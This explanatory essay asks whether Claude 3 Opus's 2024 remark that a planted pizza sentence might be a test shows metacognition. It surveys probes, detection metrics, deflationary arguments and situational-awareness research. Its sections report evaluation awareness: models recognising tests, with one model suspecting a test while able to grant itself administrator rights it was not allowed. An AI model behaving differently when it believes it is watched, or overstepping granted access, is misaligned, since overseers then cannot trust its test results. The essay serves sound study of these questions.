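# Metacognition in language models: does noticing out-of-place text count as self-awareness?

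## The pizza-topping remark and the concepts needed to judge it

Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the results to regulate them. Psychologists developed the concept to describe people. Since about 2023, researchers have also asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do anything similar. The answer matters in practice because a model with reliable access to its own processing could warn users when it is guessing, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested.

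In March 2024, shortly after Anthropic released its model Claude 3 Opus, a remark from an internal test of the model brought the question to a wide audience. The model had found a planted sentence about pizza toppings and suggested that someone might have put it there as a test. Readers immediately disagreed about what this showed. The remark could come from ordinary reading of the text, from situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as training, testing or real use), or from the model monitoring its own processing. All three are claims about function, meaning what information a system uses and what it does with it, so a person can hold any of them without a view on whether models have experiences.

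### The needle test and the remark

A needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can find one fact in a very long text. LOOM-Scope's *NIAH*, a documentation page for evaluation software, describes the procedure. The tester places a random statement (the needle) in the middle of a long text (the haystack), asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this with needles at different depths and haystacks of different lengths. The score is recall, the share of runs in which the model retrieves the needle.

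The standard version uses one needle and one haystack, a collection of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes a broader version. Each prompt used one of 30 needle-and-question pairs, chosen at random. The haystacks were Graham's essays and a crowd-sourced mix of Wikipedia articles and legal, financial and medical documents. They ran up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 500 pages. For every combination of length and needle position, the testers generated ten variations per haystack. Opus reached 99.4% average recall, and 98.3% at the full length. Claude 2.1, an earlier model, reached 94.5% and 92.7%.

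In the run that became famous, the needle was a sentence citing an "International Pizza Connoisseurs Association" for the claim that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese are the most delicious combination of pizza toppings. Opus quoted the sentence correctly, which was all the test required. It also called the sentence "very out of place" among documents on "programming languages, startups, and finding work you love", and suggested that the supposed fact might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention", because it did not fit the other topics. Opus ended by noting that the documents contained nothing else about pizza toppings.

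The printed reply opens with a line from Anthropic, "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:", and the model wrote only what follows it. The testers appended that line to every prompt because it primes the model to look for a sentence before answering, which reduces refusals.

Descriptions of the remark made stronger claims than the remark did. In its reply, Opus said the out-of-place text might be a joke or a test. In the model card, Anthropic credited Opus with an ability to "identify the synthetic nature of the task" in certain instances, and cautioned that the test's contrived nature might become a limitation as models improve. The launch announcement, reproduced in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), credits the model with recognising that the needle appeared to be "artificially inserted into the original text by a human". Alex Albert, a prompt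 engineer at Anthropic, made the strongest claim, in a post that VentureBeat reprinted. He wrote that Opus had recognised that "this had to be an artificial test constructed by us" to probe its attention, and he called this "meta-awareness". He also concluded that the industry needs to move to more realistic evaluations, a point the model card does not make. Albert's version leaves out the possibility of a joke and identifies Anthropic as the tester, and the reply supports neither change.

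Nobody outside the company can tell how often Opus produced such a remark. The model card describes it as happening "in certain instances" and the announcement "in some cases", while Albert introduced the text as "one of its outputs". There were 20 variations per combination, but the model card doesn't give the number of combinations, so the total number of trials can't be calculated. The card also doesn't identify the haystack for this example, though the topics in the reply fit Graham's essays, and *AI pulls back the curtain*, a later commentary by Nadeau, names them as the source.

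The full prompt is also unpublished, so the exact question, any further instructions and the position of the appended line are unknown. The position matters because the line may have been a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic had put nearly the same line at the start of Claude 2.1's response a few months earlier. Willison (2023), a software developer who keeps a public log of such findings, quoted that line with the label that opens the assistant's turn in front of it. If the Claude 3 line was also a prefill, Opus was continuing a sentence that someone else had started.

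### How a language model produces text

A language model computes one thing over and over: given all the text so far, how probable is each possible next token? The text so far is the context. In the pizza case it held the documents, the needle, the question and the appended line. The program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and computes again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product,

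P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply in order. Each word of the remark depended on the documents and also on the words that Opus had already produced. After the quotation the reply could have ended. Instead the next word was "However", and once that word stood in the context, some sort of reservation was by far the likeliest continuation.

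Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of mostly human writing, which includes people remarking that something looks out of place or that somebody must be testing them. Post-training then uses examples and feedback to make the model behave as a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, a post from December 2023, gives a good example of how post-training can have unplanned effects. The company had trained Claude 2.1 to make fewer unsupported claims, partly by training it not to answer from a document that lacked enough information. Anthropic came to believe that this training, or something like it, had also made the model reluctant to answer from a sentence that was out of place in its document.

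It is unknown whether Opus was trained directly to make remarks like the pizza one. Nadeau suspects it wasn't, because such remarks don't make an assistant more helpful and companies seem surprised when they report them. Both reasons are reasonable, but the post-training data are not public, and the Claude 2.1 case shows that a model can become sensitive to misplaced sentences without anyone intending to teach it that.

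Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers that the network computes between taking in text and putting out probabilities. Each token becomes a long list of numbers (a vector), and each layer of the network updates the vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. If anything in Opus registered that the pizza sentence did not fit, it did so in the activations.

Researchers can read activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier. They collect activations h from texts labelled, for example, "contains a planted sentence" or "untouched", and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe works on new texts, the activations carry information about the label in an easily readable form, but this alone does not show that the model uses it. A probe might detect "this is a test" in the activations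 of a model that would give the same answers without that information.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer. They produce this text token by token, just as they produce the answer, and later tokens depend on it. But it can leave out things that influenced the answer, so it may not be a complete record of what happened inside the model. Researchers use the term "verbalised awareness" for cases where a model states in its reasoning or its answer that it is being tested. The pizza remark, which appeared in the answer, only partly fits this description because the reply left open the possibility of a joke.

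### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the term "metacognition" in the 1970s. His definition, usually cited from a 1979 article, covers both knowledge about cognition and control of cognition. In his examples, a person engages in metacognition when they notice that A is harder to learn than B, or realise that they should double-check C before accepting it as fact.

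Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later gave experimenters a more workable division of metacognition into monitoring, which is judging the state of one's own memory or thinking, and control, which is using that judgement to guide what one does next. For example, a student learning Spanish words might cover the English column, test herself, and find that *perro* comes easily while *desarrollo* feels shaky. That judgement is monitoring. If she then spends her last ten minutes on the shaky words, that is control. But she might judge correctly which words are weak and still start again from the top of the list, without using what she noticed. She might also drill *desarrollo* only because her teacher had marked it as difficult, without judging her own memory.

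An observer who sees only the ten minutes of drilling cannot tell these cases apart, and research on language models has the same problem. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts the same loop of monitoring and control but finds no clear definition of metacognition in a language model. Many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its answer, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. Others mean a model's ability to evaluate its own competence from its internal representations, or its internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. One uses a stricter definition, under which the model must change its strategy when the task changes and performance would otherwise drop, and the change must leave observable traces. A model could meet the first definition and none of the others,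 so saying that it "shows metacognition" means little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

Nelson and Narens divide metacognition into monitoring and control, and the pizza remark is weak evidence of either. Monitoring would require a judgement about the model's own processing, but the reply contains a judgement about documents. Control would require something to change as a result, but Opus gave the answer it would have given anyway and added a comment. Claude 2.1's behaviour looked more like control, because it often withheld the answer when faced with a misplaced sentence. But withholding an answer because a document seems inadequate may not involve any assessment of the model's own state.

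### Three explanations and how to separate them

Different causes can produce the same words. Researchers can find out which cause is responsible by changing one factor, holding the others fixed and seeing whether the words change.

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | The request to comment | The documents and the question | The remark disappears |
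| Context-sensitive response | The fit between the needle and its surroundings | The instructions | The remark changes or disappears |
| Self-monitoring | The model's activations | Every word of the text | The remark changes |

One possible explanation is that the prompt asked the model to point out anything odd. In that case the model was completing a task, and it would stop making the remark once the experimenter deleted the request. This is a weak explanation of the pizza case based on what Anthropic has published, because neither the question about toppings nor the appended line asks where the sentence came from. It remains possible because the rest of the prompt is unpublished, and because the appended line asks for the "most relevant" sentence, which raises the question of how the sentence relates to the documents. Post-training also works rather like a standing instruction. If Anthropic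 had taught its models to flag doubtful sources, editing the prompt would not remove that training, and a model that still made the remark after the request was deleted would still be doing something it had been told to do.

The second explanation is that the remark is a context-sensitive response, meaning that it changes with the content of the prompt whether or not the model is instructed to do so. An experimenter could test this on Opus by keeping the pizza sentence and replacing the essays with Italian recipes, or by keeping the essays and replacing the pizza sentence with one about startups. If the remark appears only when the sentence clashes with the surrounding text, the clash is causing it.

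The model card contains no such comparison, but Anthropic had made a similar one with Claude 2.1. Gregory Kamradt, who tested that model in November 2023, had inserted a sentence into Graham's essays saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When asked for the most fun thing to do in the city, Claude 2.1 often replied that the essay gave no definite answer. Anthropic got a similar result when it inserted a sentence declaring a "National Needle Hunting Day" into an appropriations bill. The model detected the reference but was reluctant to treat the holiday as real. Anthropic then asked about a line that was originally in the essays, on what Graham did a few hours before Yahoo announced its purchase of his company Viaweb. Claude 2.1 answered correctly wherever the line appeared in the text, without a change to the prompt's format.

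That is decent evidence that fit with the surroundings matters, although the two cases also differ in other ways. The Viaweb question is about a dated event, while the San Francisco question is about a matter of taste. The wording of the planted sentence ("best") also doesn't match the wording of the question ("most fun"), so a pedantic reader could have objected for that reason. A tighter experiment would place the same sentence in a text where it belongs and in one where it does not.

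Even a perfect version of that experiment would not rule out self-monitoring. Once training has fixed the network's weights, its activations depend on the text it is given, so changing the text also changes the internal state. If the remark then disappears, the model may have been responding to the clash in the text, or it may have been reporting an internal sign of difficulty that disappeared along with the clash. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to keep the text the same and change the network's internal state directly.

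Concept injection changes a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Researchers find a vector that stands for a concept, such as "ocean", and add it to the activations while the model runs. They then ask the model whether anything unusual is going on in its processing. If the model answers accurately when the vector is present and says no when it isn't, reading the text cannot explain the difference. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) is part of the research on such self-reports. A changed answer is necessary for self-monitoring but not sufficient, because an "ocean" vector makes a model more likely to produce words about the sea even without self-monitoring. The report must also be about the internal state, though how strict that condition should be is disputed.

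This third intervention would do little to separate the two explanations of the pizza remark. Suppose researchers found the activations that register the clash and dampened them, leaving the documents unchanged, and the remark went away. That would show that the remark depends on an internal representation of the clash. But the context-sensitive explanation predicts the same result, since the model also reads the documents through its activations. The experiment separates the two explanations only if the remark is about the model's processing, and this one hardly is. The reasons it gives are all facts about the documents: what they discuss, and that pizza comes up nowhere else. The words "if I was paying attention" do refer to the model, but as part of a guess at what someone else intended. Also, only Anthropic could run the experiment, because it requires access to Opus's internals, which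 the company never released.

A response can have more than one of these causes, as Kamradt's test on Claude 2.1 shows. The misplaced sentence made the model reluctant to answer, but adding one line to the model's own turn, about the most relevant sentence in the context, raised its score from 27% to 98%. The refusals therefore depended on both the prompt and the poor fit of the sentence. Opus received nearly the same line and retrieved the needle almost every time, yet in some runs it still commented on the clash. Perhaps the line removed the reluctance to answer but not the sensitivity to misplaced text, which then showed only in comments. That is a guess, and nobody has published the runs without the line that would test it.

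### Measuring detection

Remarks of this kind became much more frequent after 2024. Nadeau, writing less than two years after the pizza test, calls them commonplace, and Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, often recognised when it was being tested. This doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes tests from other conversations, because a model that called everything a test would also identify every test correctly.

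Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 documents, 10 of which contain a planted sentence, and counts how often the model remarks on one. Judging how well the model detects planted sentences requires two rates. The hit rate is the share of positive cases (the 10 documents with a planted sentence) that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases (the 90 untouched documents) that it flags by mistake.

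| | Model remarks | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence planted | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Untouched | 9 | 81 | 90 |

The hit rate is 7/10, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 9/90, or 10%. Plain accuracy, the share of all documents that the model gets right, is (7 + 81)/100 = 88%. A model that never remarks on anything scores higher, at 90%, because it gets all 90 untouched documents right, even though it misses all 10 planted sentences.

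Balanced accuracy repairs this by averaging the rates at which the detector is right on the positive and on the negative cases:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (hit rate + (1 − false positive rate))

The first model scores ½ × (70% + 90%) = 80%. The silent model scores ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, the same as answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss. The table also shows that only 7 of the first model's 16 remarks were correct. When planted sentences are rare, even a modest false positive rate can produce more false alarms than hits.

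These figures all depend on how readily the detector gives a "yes". Many detectors, including linear probes, give a score, and the experimenter chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose that, of six of the hundred documents, three are planted and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three are untouched and score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The planted document scores higher in eight of the nine possible planted-untouched pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Balanced accuracy is 67% with a threshold of 0.5 and 83% with a threshold of 0.65, even though the ranking of the documents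 is the same.

Almost none of these quantities are known for the pizza test. The 99.4% score measures retrieval, not how often Opus flagged the needle as out of place. The public record contains one example of Opus doing so, a vague indication that there were others, and no false positive rate. To measure that rate, Anthropic would have had to ask Opus about odd but genuine sentences in Graham's essays and count how often it called them insertions too. The closest thing on record is the Viaweb question put to Claude 2.1, which concerned a different model and behaviour.

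A low rate of spontaneous remarks also does not show that the model failed to register the planted sentence, because the threshold for volunteering a comment may be high. A model that comments in one run out of fifty could still have a clear internal signal in the other forty-nine, which a probe or a direct question would reveal.

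## The case that the model was only reading its prompt

Nadeau recalls that most of the AI experts who commented on the pizza remark in March 2024 played it down. Many of them held that Opus was imitating human-written remarks in its pretraining data. On this view, the prompt and the habits Opus acquired in training fully explain the reply, without any need for self-awareness.

Chris Russell, an AI expert at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'* that a model trained to produce human-like text will say that a suspiciously easy task might be a test, because that is "exactly the kind of thing a person would say". He thought it was neat that Opus had said this in the right context, but didn't consider it evidence of self-awareness. Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at the chip company Nvidia,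 attributed the apparent self-awareness to post-training. Marques's *Artificial intelligence Claude 3 recognizes that it is being tested* reports his argument that the people who write and rank example answers introduce this pattern by favouring answers they find acceptable or interesting. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, called Anthropic's framing "pretty irresponsible".

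Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who also worked at Hugging Face, was more worried. *An OpenAI Rival Developed a Model That Appears to Have 'Metacognition'* (Shibu, 2024) quotes her as saying, "That's fairly terrifying, no?" In the longer comment that Marques gives, she explains that a system able to tell when a person is manipulating it could use that to decide whether to comply. This worry stands even if Russell and Fan are entirely right, because a model that detects manipulation only by reading its prompt can still act on what it reads.

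None of these quick reactions is a full argument. A stronger version has to explain why the sentence stood out, where the comment on it came from, and why an assistant would comment without being asked.

### How improbable the sentence was

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is, given the text before it:

surprisal(t) = −log₂ P(t | earlier text)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a token's probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/256 has 8. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens.

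Suppose the pizza sentence has 25 tokens (all numbers here are invented). Among Italian recipes, each token has probability 1/8, or 3 bits, so the sentence comes to 25 × 3 = 75 bits. Among essays on startups, each token has probability 1/256, or 8 bits, so it comes to 25 × 8 = 200 bits. The 125-bit gap makes the sentence 2¹²⁵ (about 4 × 10³⁷) times less probable among the essays. Real probabilities would vary much more from token to token. "Pizza" would be very unexpected in an essay about programming languages, while "cheese" after "goat" would be easy to predict anywhere, so a few words would account for most of the gap.

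The pizza sentence stands out because it would be fairly predictable in a cookbook but isn't here. High surprisal alone doesn't make a sentence look planted, since a phone number is hard to predict in any document and doesn't seem out of place for that reason. To register that the pizza sentence would fit better in a cookbook, a model needs some representation of what the surrounding documents are about, which it needs anyway to predict their next words.

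Opus gave the clash of topics as its reason for flagging the sentence, and a reader could find that clash by listing what each document discusses. Someone could still argue that a model which flags a surprising sentence is monitoring itself, because surprisal depends on the model's probabilities as well as on the text. But the network doesn't receive those probabilities as input. While it processes a prompt, the next token is whatever the user supplied, however improbable the model made it. Opus may have used some trace in its activations of the mismatch between its predictions and the text, but the reply gives no reason to think that it did.

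### Where the words came from

People often write complaints or jokes about trick questions and attention checks, such as the absurd instructions teachers hide in worksheets and the survey items that tell respondents to tick a particular box to prove they are reading. When a silly line turns up in a serious document, two stock explanations are that somebody is joking and that somebody is checking whether the reader is paying attention. Opus offered exactly those two and didn't choose between them, as one would expect if it was drawing on common human responses.

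VentureBeat suggested, more specifically, that Opus could have learned about needle-in-a-haystack tests from its training data and matched the structure of its prompt to them. That is possible, but learning about attention checks on people would have been enough to explain the response, and the phrase "if I was paying attention" fits those checks at least as well.

Nadeau agrees that models learned this behaviour from human writers, but he denies that they are repeating memorised text, because they make such remarks about inputs that can't have been in their training data. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4, a later Anthropic model, could give itself administrator rights over a tool it wasn't supposed to access. It reasoned that this might be "a test of decision-making under pressure". When testers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to make a password-hashing function run impossibly fast, it called the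 request a trick and probably a "honeypot", meaning bait.

These cases refute the crudest deflationary claim, that the model repeats stored sentences. But the model could still have learned a general habit of suspicion from people and be applying it to new text, which would count as reading, even if it is impressive.

### What post-training adds

People also find plenty of documents odd without saying so, which is why the argument needs Fan's point about ranking. In the usual idealised account of training on human preferences, the probability of a reply changes like this:

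P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward, which is higher for replies that people prefer, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that before this training, 1 reply in 100 comments on a misplaced sentence, and that people's liking for such comments raises r/β by 3 (these numbers are also invented). The odds of a comment grow by a factor of e³, about 20, so comments now appear in about 17 replies in 100. This can happen without anyone writing a training example about planted sentences, so Nadeau's doubt that companies would deliberately train models to make such remarks is a weak objection to Fan.

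Anthropic says it trained Claude 2.1, which came shortly before Opus, with a large amount of feedback on real long-document tasks, such as summarising the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public. Compared with Claude 2.0, it gave 30% fewer incorrect answers and was three to four times less likely to wrongly claim that a document supported a statement. Such training rewards a model for checking whether a source justifies an answer, so a remark that the only source is a stray sentence about pizza looks like a natural by-product.

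One detail in the post weakens the comparison with the Viaweb sentence, which belonged in the text and which Claude 2.1 supposedly found every time. Anthropic says that opening the reply with the line about the most relevant sentence also improved performance on questions about sentences that belonged, to between 90% and 95% on the Viaweb example. For performance to improve, Claude 2.1 must sometimes have failed on those sentences too. So it may have been reluctant to answer from any single sentence, and more reluctant when the sentence was out of place.

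Some developers publish versions of a model from each stage of its training, which allows a more direct check. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested the smaller and larger versions of Olmo3. They took 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, sampled three replies to each, and had another model grade every reply from 0 to 3 for signs that Olmo3 knew it was being evaluated. In the smaller model, the share of replies scoring above 0 rose from 0.5% after pretraining to 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. In the larger model, it rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, then reached 6.1% in the final version, which writes out its reasoning. A linear probe could already distinguish test prompts from real conversations in the pretrained models, though it did so better after fine-tuning.

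This fits the idea that models learn the distinction in pretraining and that post-training makes them mention it more often. But all of the increase after fine-tuning was in grade 1, which covers weak or ambiguous signs. Replies in the two explicit grades became rarer, falling from 0.3% to 0.2% in the smaller model and from 0.5% to 0.1% in the larger one, though there were so few that the drop may be noise. A hedged remark like the one about pizza might well get grade 1. The results can't show that anyone rewarded such hints, because fine-tuning also makes a model discuss the user's request more in general.

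### Whether the inference needs a model of oneself

Surprisal can explain why Opus called the sentence out of place, but not why it suspected that somebody had inserted the sentence as a test. Sentences end up in the wrong document for many reasons, including careless pasting, so a reader needs further evidence to suspect a test. The prompt contained some, because the user asked about the one sentence in hundreds of pages that didn't belong.

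Invented numbers can again illustrate the inference. Of a million long-document prompts, 1,000 are retrieval tests, and 500 of those ask about a sentence that clashes with everything around it. About 100 of the 999,000 ordinary prompts, or 1 in 10,000, do the same. A reader of such a prompt should therefore put the probability of a test at 500/600, or about 83%. Opus cited only the clash and not the question, so it may have based its suspicion on a cruder inference.

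Every quantity in that calculation concerns testers and users, not the reader, so a human given the same prompt could do the same sum. The reply uses "I", but a survey respondent would use the same word, and post-training teaches a model to write an assistant's answers in the first person. The inference would need a model of oneself if it relied on something true of Opus and false of a human reader, such as being a system that developers run needle tests on before release. The reply contains nothing of this kind. VentureBeat's explanation may leave more room for self-awareness than the one about attention checks. If Opus recognised a needle test as a test for language models and applied that knowledge to itself, it used the fact that it is a language model.

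Noticing that a text looks like a test item is also different from thinking that someone is running a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on several sets of prompts and had another model judge separately whether its written reasoning mentioned each of these.

| Prompts | Mentions a test question | Mentions an intent to test |
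|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak version (harmful requests disguised to get past refusals) | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

So a model can recognise exam questions without mentioning an examiner, and it can also suspect that someone is testing it when the prompt doesn't look like an exam question. The pizza remark is a suspicion of this second kind, since a question about toppings doesn't look like an exam question. It goes beyond recognising a format, but it is still a view about someone else's intentions. The WildChat row also suggests that suspicion depends more on what a request says than on who actually sent it. Qwen voiced suspicion in 9.5% of these real conversations,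 compared with 7.5% on StrongREJECT, another test made of harmful requests. Some WildChat users may really have been testing the model, though, so some of those suspicions may have been correct.

Other remarks are harder for the deflationary view to explain. Nadeau describes how the model QwQ-32B, asked to help intimidate a Black family, reasoned that the user might be "trying to see if I'll comply". Such a test makes sense only if whoever receives the request might refuse. Nadeau concludes that the model was drawing on facts it knew about itself. A defender of the deflationary view could reply that a human employee might think the same about an outrageous request, but anyone who says this already accepts that the model represents the role it occupies.

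### Whether the argument explains away people too

On the deflationary view, Opus was doing what is commonly called *pattern-matching*. The essay *Against LLM Reductionism* describes how people make language models seem less remarkable by calling their inner workings shallow, often on the grounds that they only match patterns or rephrase the web. But a student who mutters that an exam question must be a trick also learned that suspicion from other people, and her brain matches patterns too. Anyone who dismisses the model's remark for these reasons would have to dismiss hers as well.

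The objection works against any argument that relies on where the words came from. Russell told Live Science that a convincing demonstration has to be spontaneous, not learned by copying someone else. If that condition ruled out learned phrases, almost everything anyone says would fail it.

However, the deflationary view doesn't require the condition. It is about what the remark depends on, and it applies equally to the student. Her remark is a judgement about an exam paper and its writer, and by itself it is little evidence of whether she monitors her own thinking. There are other reasons to believe she does. For example, she can say which Spanish words feel shaky, and she turns out to be right when she tests herself.

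Russell's own example illustrates this point better than his condition does. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on an orangutan where the animal can't see it directly, and watches whether it touches the spot after looking in a mirror. Russell imagines a robot that copies this behaviour by touching itself wherever it sees a dot on another animal or robot. It would pass the test without recognising its reflection. To detect this, the experimenter can replace the mirror with a window and put a second robot with a dot behind the glass. The copying robot would then touch its own clean forehead, while a robot that recognises its own reflection would have no reason to.

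### Evidence that would count against this view

More explicit remarks wouldn't be enough to show self-awareness. Nolan reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." That is more direct than anything in the pizza reply, but people say such things too, and a model could produce it just by reading its prompt well.

Better evidence would come from tests that models can't recognise by their form or from memory. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses two categories for the reasons models give for thinking a prompt is a test: the rigid formatting typical of tests, and recall of a known benchmark. Both are compatible with the deflationary view, so an experimenter would have to use unpublished tasks and match their wording to real requests. This is difficult because a tiny cue may be enough.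 Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation. On one set of reasoning problems, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The two kinds of prompt may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the model relied on the first word. Even success on well-matched tasks might only show that the model detects subtler cues.

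An experiment modelled on Russell's mirror could test whether the "I" in the remark reflects self-knowledge. The experimenter gives a model the same documents and question, but says that a teacher gave them to a student, and asks why the pizza sentence is there. If the model is as likely to output "to test whether the student was paying attention" in this version as "to test if I was" in the original, knowledge of people who write tests is enough to explain both answers. If it instead explains its own case using facts that apply only to language models, and leaves those facts out when explaining the student's, it is using some knowledge of what it is.

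A developer could also test the claim about human writing by removing remarks about trick questions and attention checks from the pretraining data and training a second model on the rest. If that model suspected tests just as often, the remarks couldn't be the source of the behaviour, though the model might still have derived its suspicion from other things people write about each other.

The strongest evidence that a model wasn't only reading its prompt would be accurate reports that the prompt can't explain. Researchers could give two models the same text and ask a question whose true answer differs between them, such as which of two problems each model is more likely to get wrong. If each model were right about itself and less accurate about the other, reading the prompt couldn't explain the difference.

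## The case that recognising a test is knowledge of one's own situation

Even if Opus only read its prompt, it may have learned something about itself, because a prompt can contain information about what is happening to the model reading it. On this view, the pizza remark is a modest but real piece of self-knowledge. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the first anecdotal case of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Heidari and colleagues count evaluation awareness as part of situational awareness. Whether the remark shows either kind of awareness depends on what a model has to know to qualify, and on what the word "me" adds to "someone is testing me".

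### What a situationally aware model knows

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, set three conditions. A model M is situationally aware if:

1. M knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like M, about as well as a human engineer does.
2. M can recognise which of these stages it is currently in, where the stages differ enough to tell apart.
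3. M's knowledge of both kinds is self-locating.

They explain the third condition with a story in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He now knows a fact about Brad Pitt, but he won't look for the pills until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know everything about how developers test language models and never apply it to itself.

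In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues turn the conditions into behaviour that an experimenter could check. M knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every phrasing of the question whether the proposition is true. The third condition then becomes

M knows that ŷ is the highest-reward output for x ⇒ M(x) = ŷ

where M(x) is what the model produces for the input x. They don't claim that this is a particularly good formalisation, and it does have an odd consequence. A model that knew which answer would score best on a test, but gave an honest answer that scored worse, would fail the condition without lacking any knowledge. The formula measures self-location and the pursuit of reward together.

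In 2023, Berglund and colleagues believed that pretrained models of about GPT-3's level did not meet the second or third condition for situational awareness. They instead tested one ingredient of it, out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but gave no examples of Pangolin's answers. Then they asked how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary question in English. The models failed when the training text repeated the same descriptions, but succeeded when it contained 300 paraphrases of each. They partly succeeded even when the prompt identified Pangolin only indirectly, for example by the company that made it. Larger models did better.

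Opus would have needed this ability if its suspicion came from documents about needle tests, since the published part of its prompt doesn't mention such tests. But the chatbot experiment doesn't meet the third condition. The prompts told the model whose answer to give, so it never had to work out that it was Pangolin.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a set of question-answering and instruction-following tests. It has seven task categories and over 13,000 questions, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes SAD tasks that require a model to report facts about itself, recognise text it wrote, identify its deployment context, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. In one category, Stages, the model must classify short excerpts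 as coming from a test or from real use.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to respond in German if the reader is an AI and in English otherwise. Following it correctly takes self-knowledge as well as reading skill, because a person and a model who agree about what every word means should still answer in different languages.

Passing such an item may take little self-knowledge, though, because post-training teaches chatbots to call themselves AIs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for situational awareness as conflicted for similar reasons. Models that recognise public benchmarks may have memorised them, and models that describe their own behaviour may be using a learned template. The review also notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions,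 so SAD may partly measure general ability.

The correlation is the weaker objection, because working out where you are takes general knowledge, and a moderate correlation still leaves much of the variation unexplained. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, MMLU scores would account for 0.6² = 36% of the variation in SAD scores. The objection about templates is harder to answer, because Brad Pitt could learn to say "I am Brad Pitt" by rote and still not take his medicine.

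SAD's original results are dated because they cover models from 2024 or earlier. *EvalDetectBench* provides newer figures for the ability covered by SAD's Stages category. In it, 12 models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89.

### From the text to the reader

"This document contains a planted sentence" is a claim about a text, and its truth doesn't depend on who reads it. "Someone planted the sentence to test whoever reads it" adds a person with an intention but doesn't identify the reader. "Someone is testing me" identifies the speaker as the one being tested. According to the argument for self-knowledge, a system that draws this last conclusion and uses it has self-locating knowledge. Opus reached a hedged version of that conclusion when it suggested that the sentence might be there "to test if I was paying attention".

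The philosopher John Perry showed why it matters whether people recognise that a belief is about themselves. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with every lap, but he never caught up. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

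If "I" is replaced with a name, the belief no longer explains why Perry stopped. Had he come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which uses "I" again. A true belief about oneself isn't enough either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees a man with a leaking sack and doesn't recognise himself. He points at the man and correctly says "he is making a mess", but speeds up to catch him instead of stopping.

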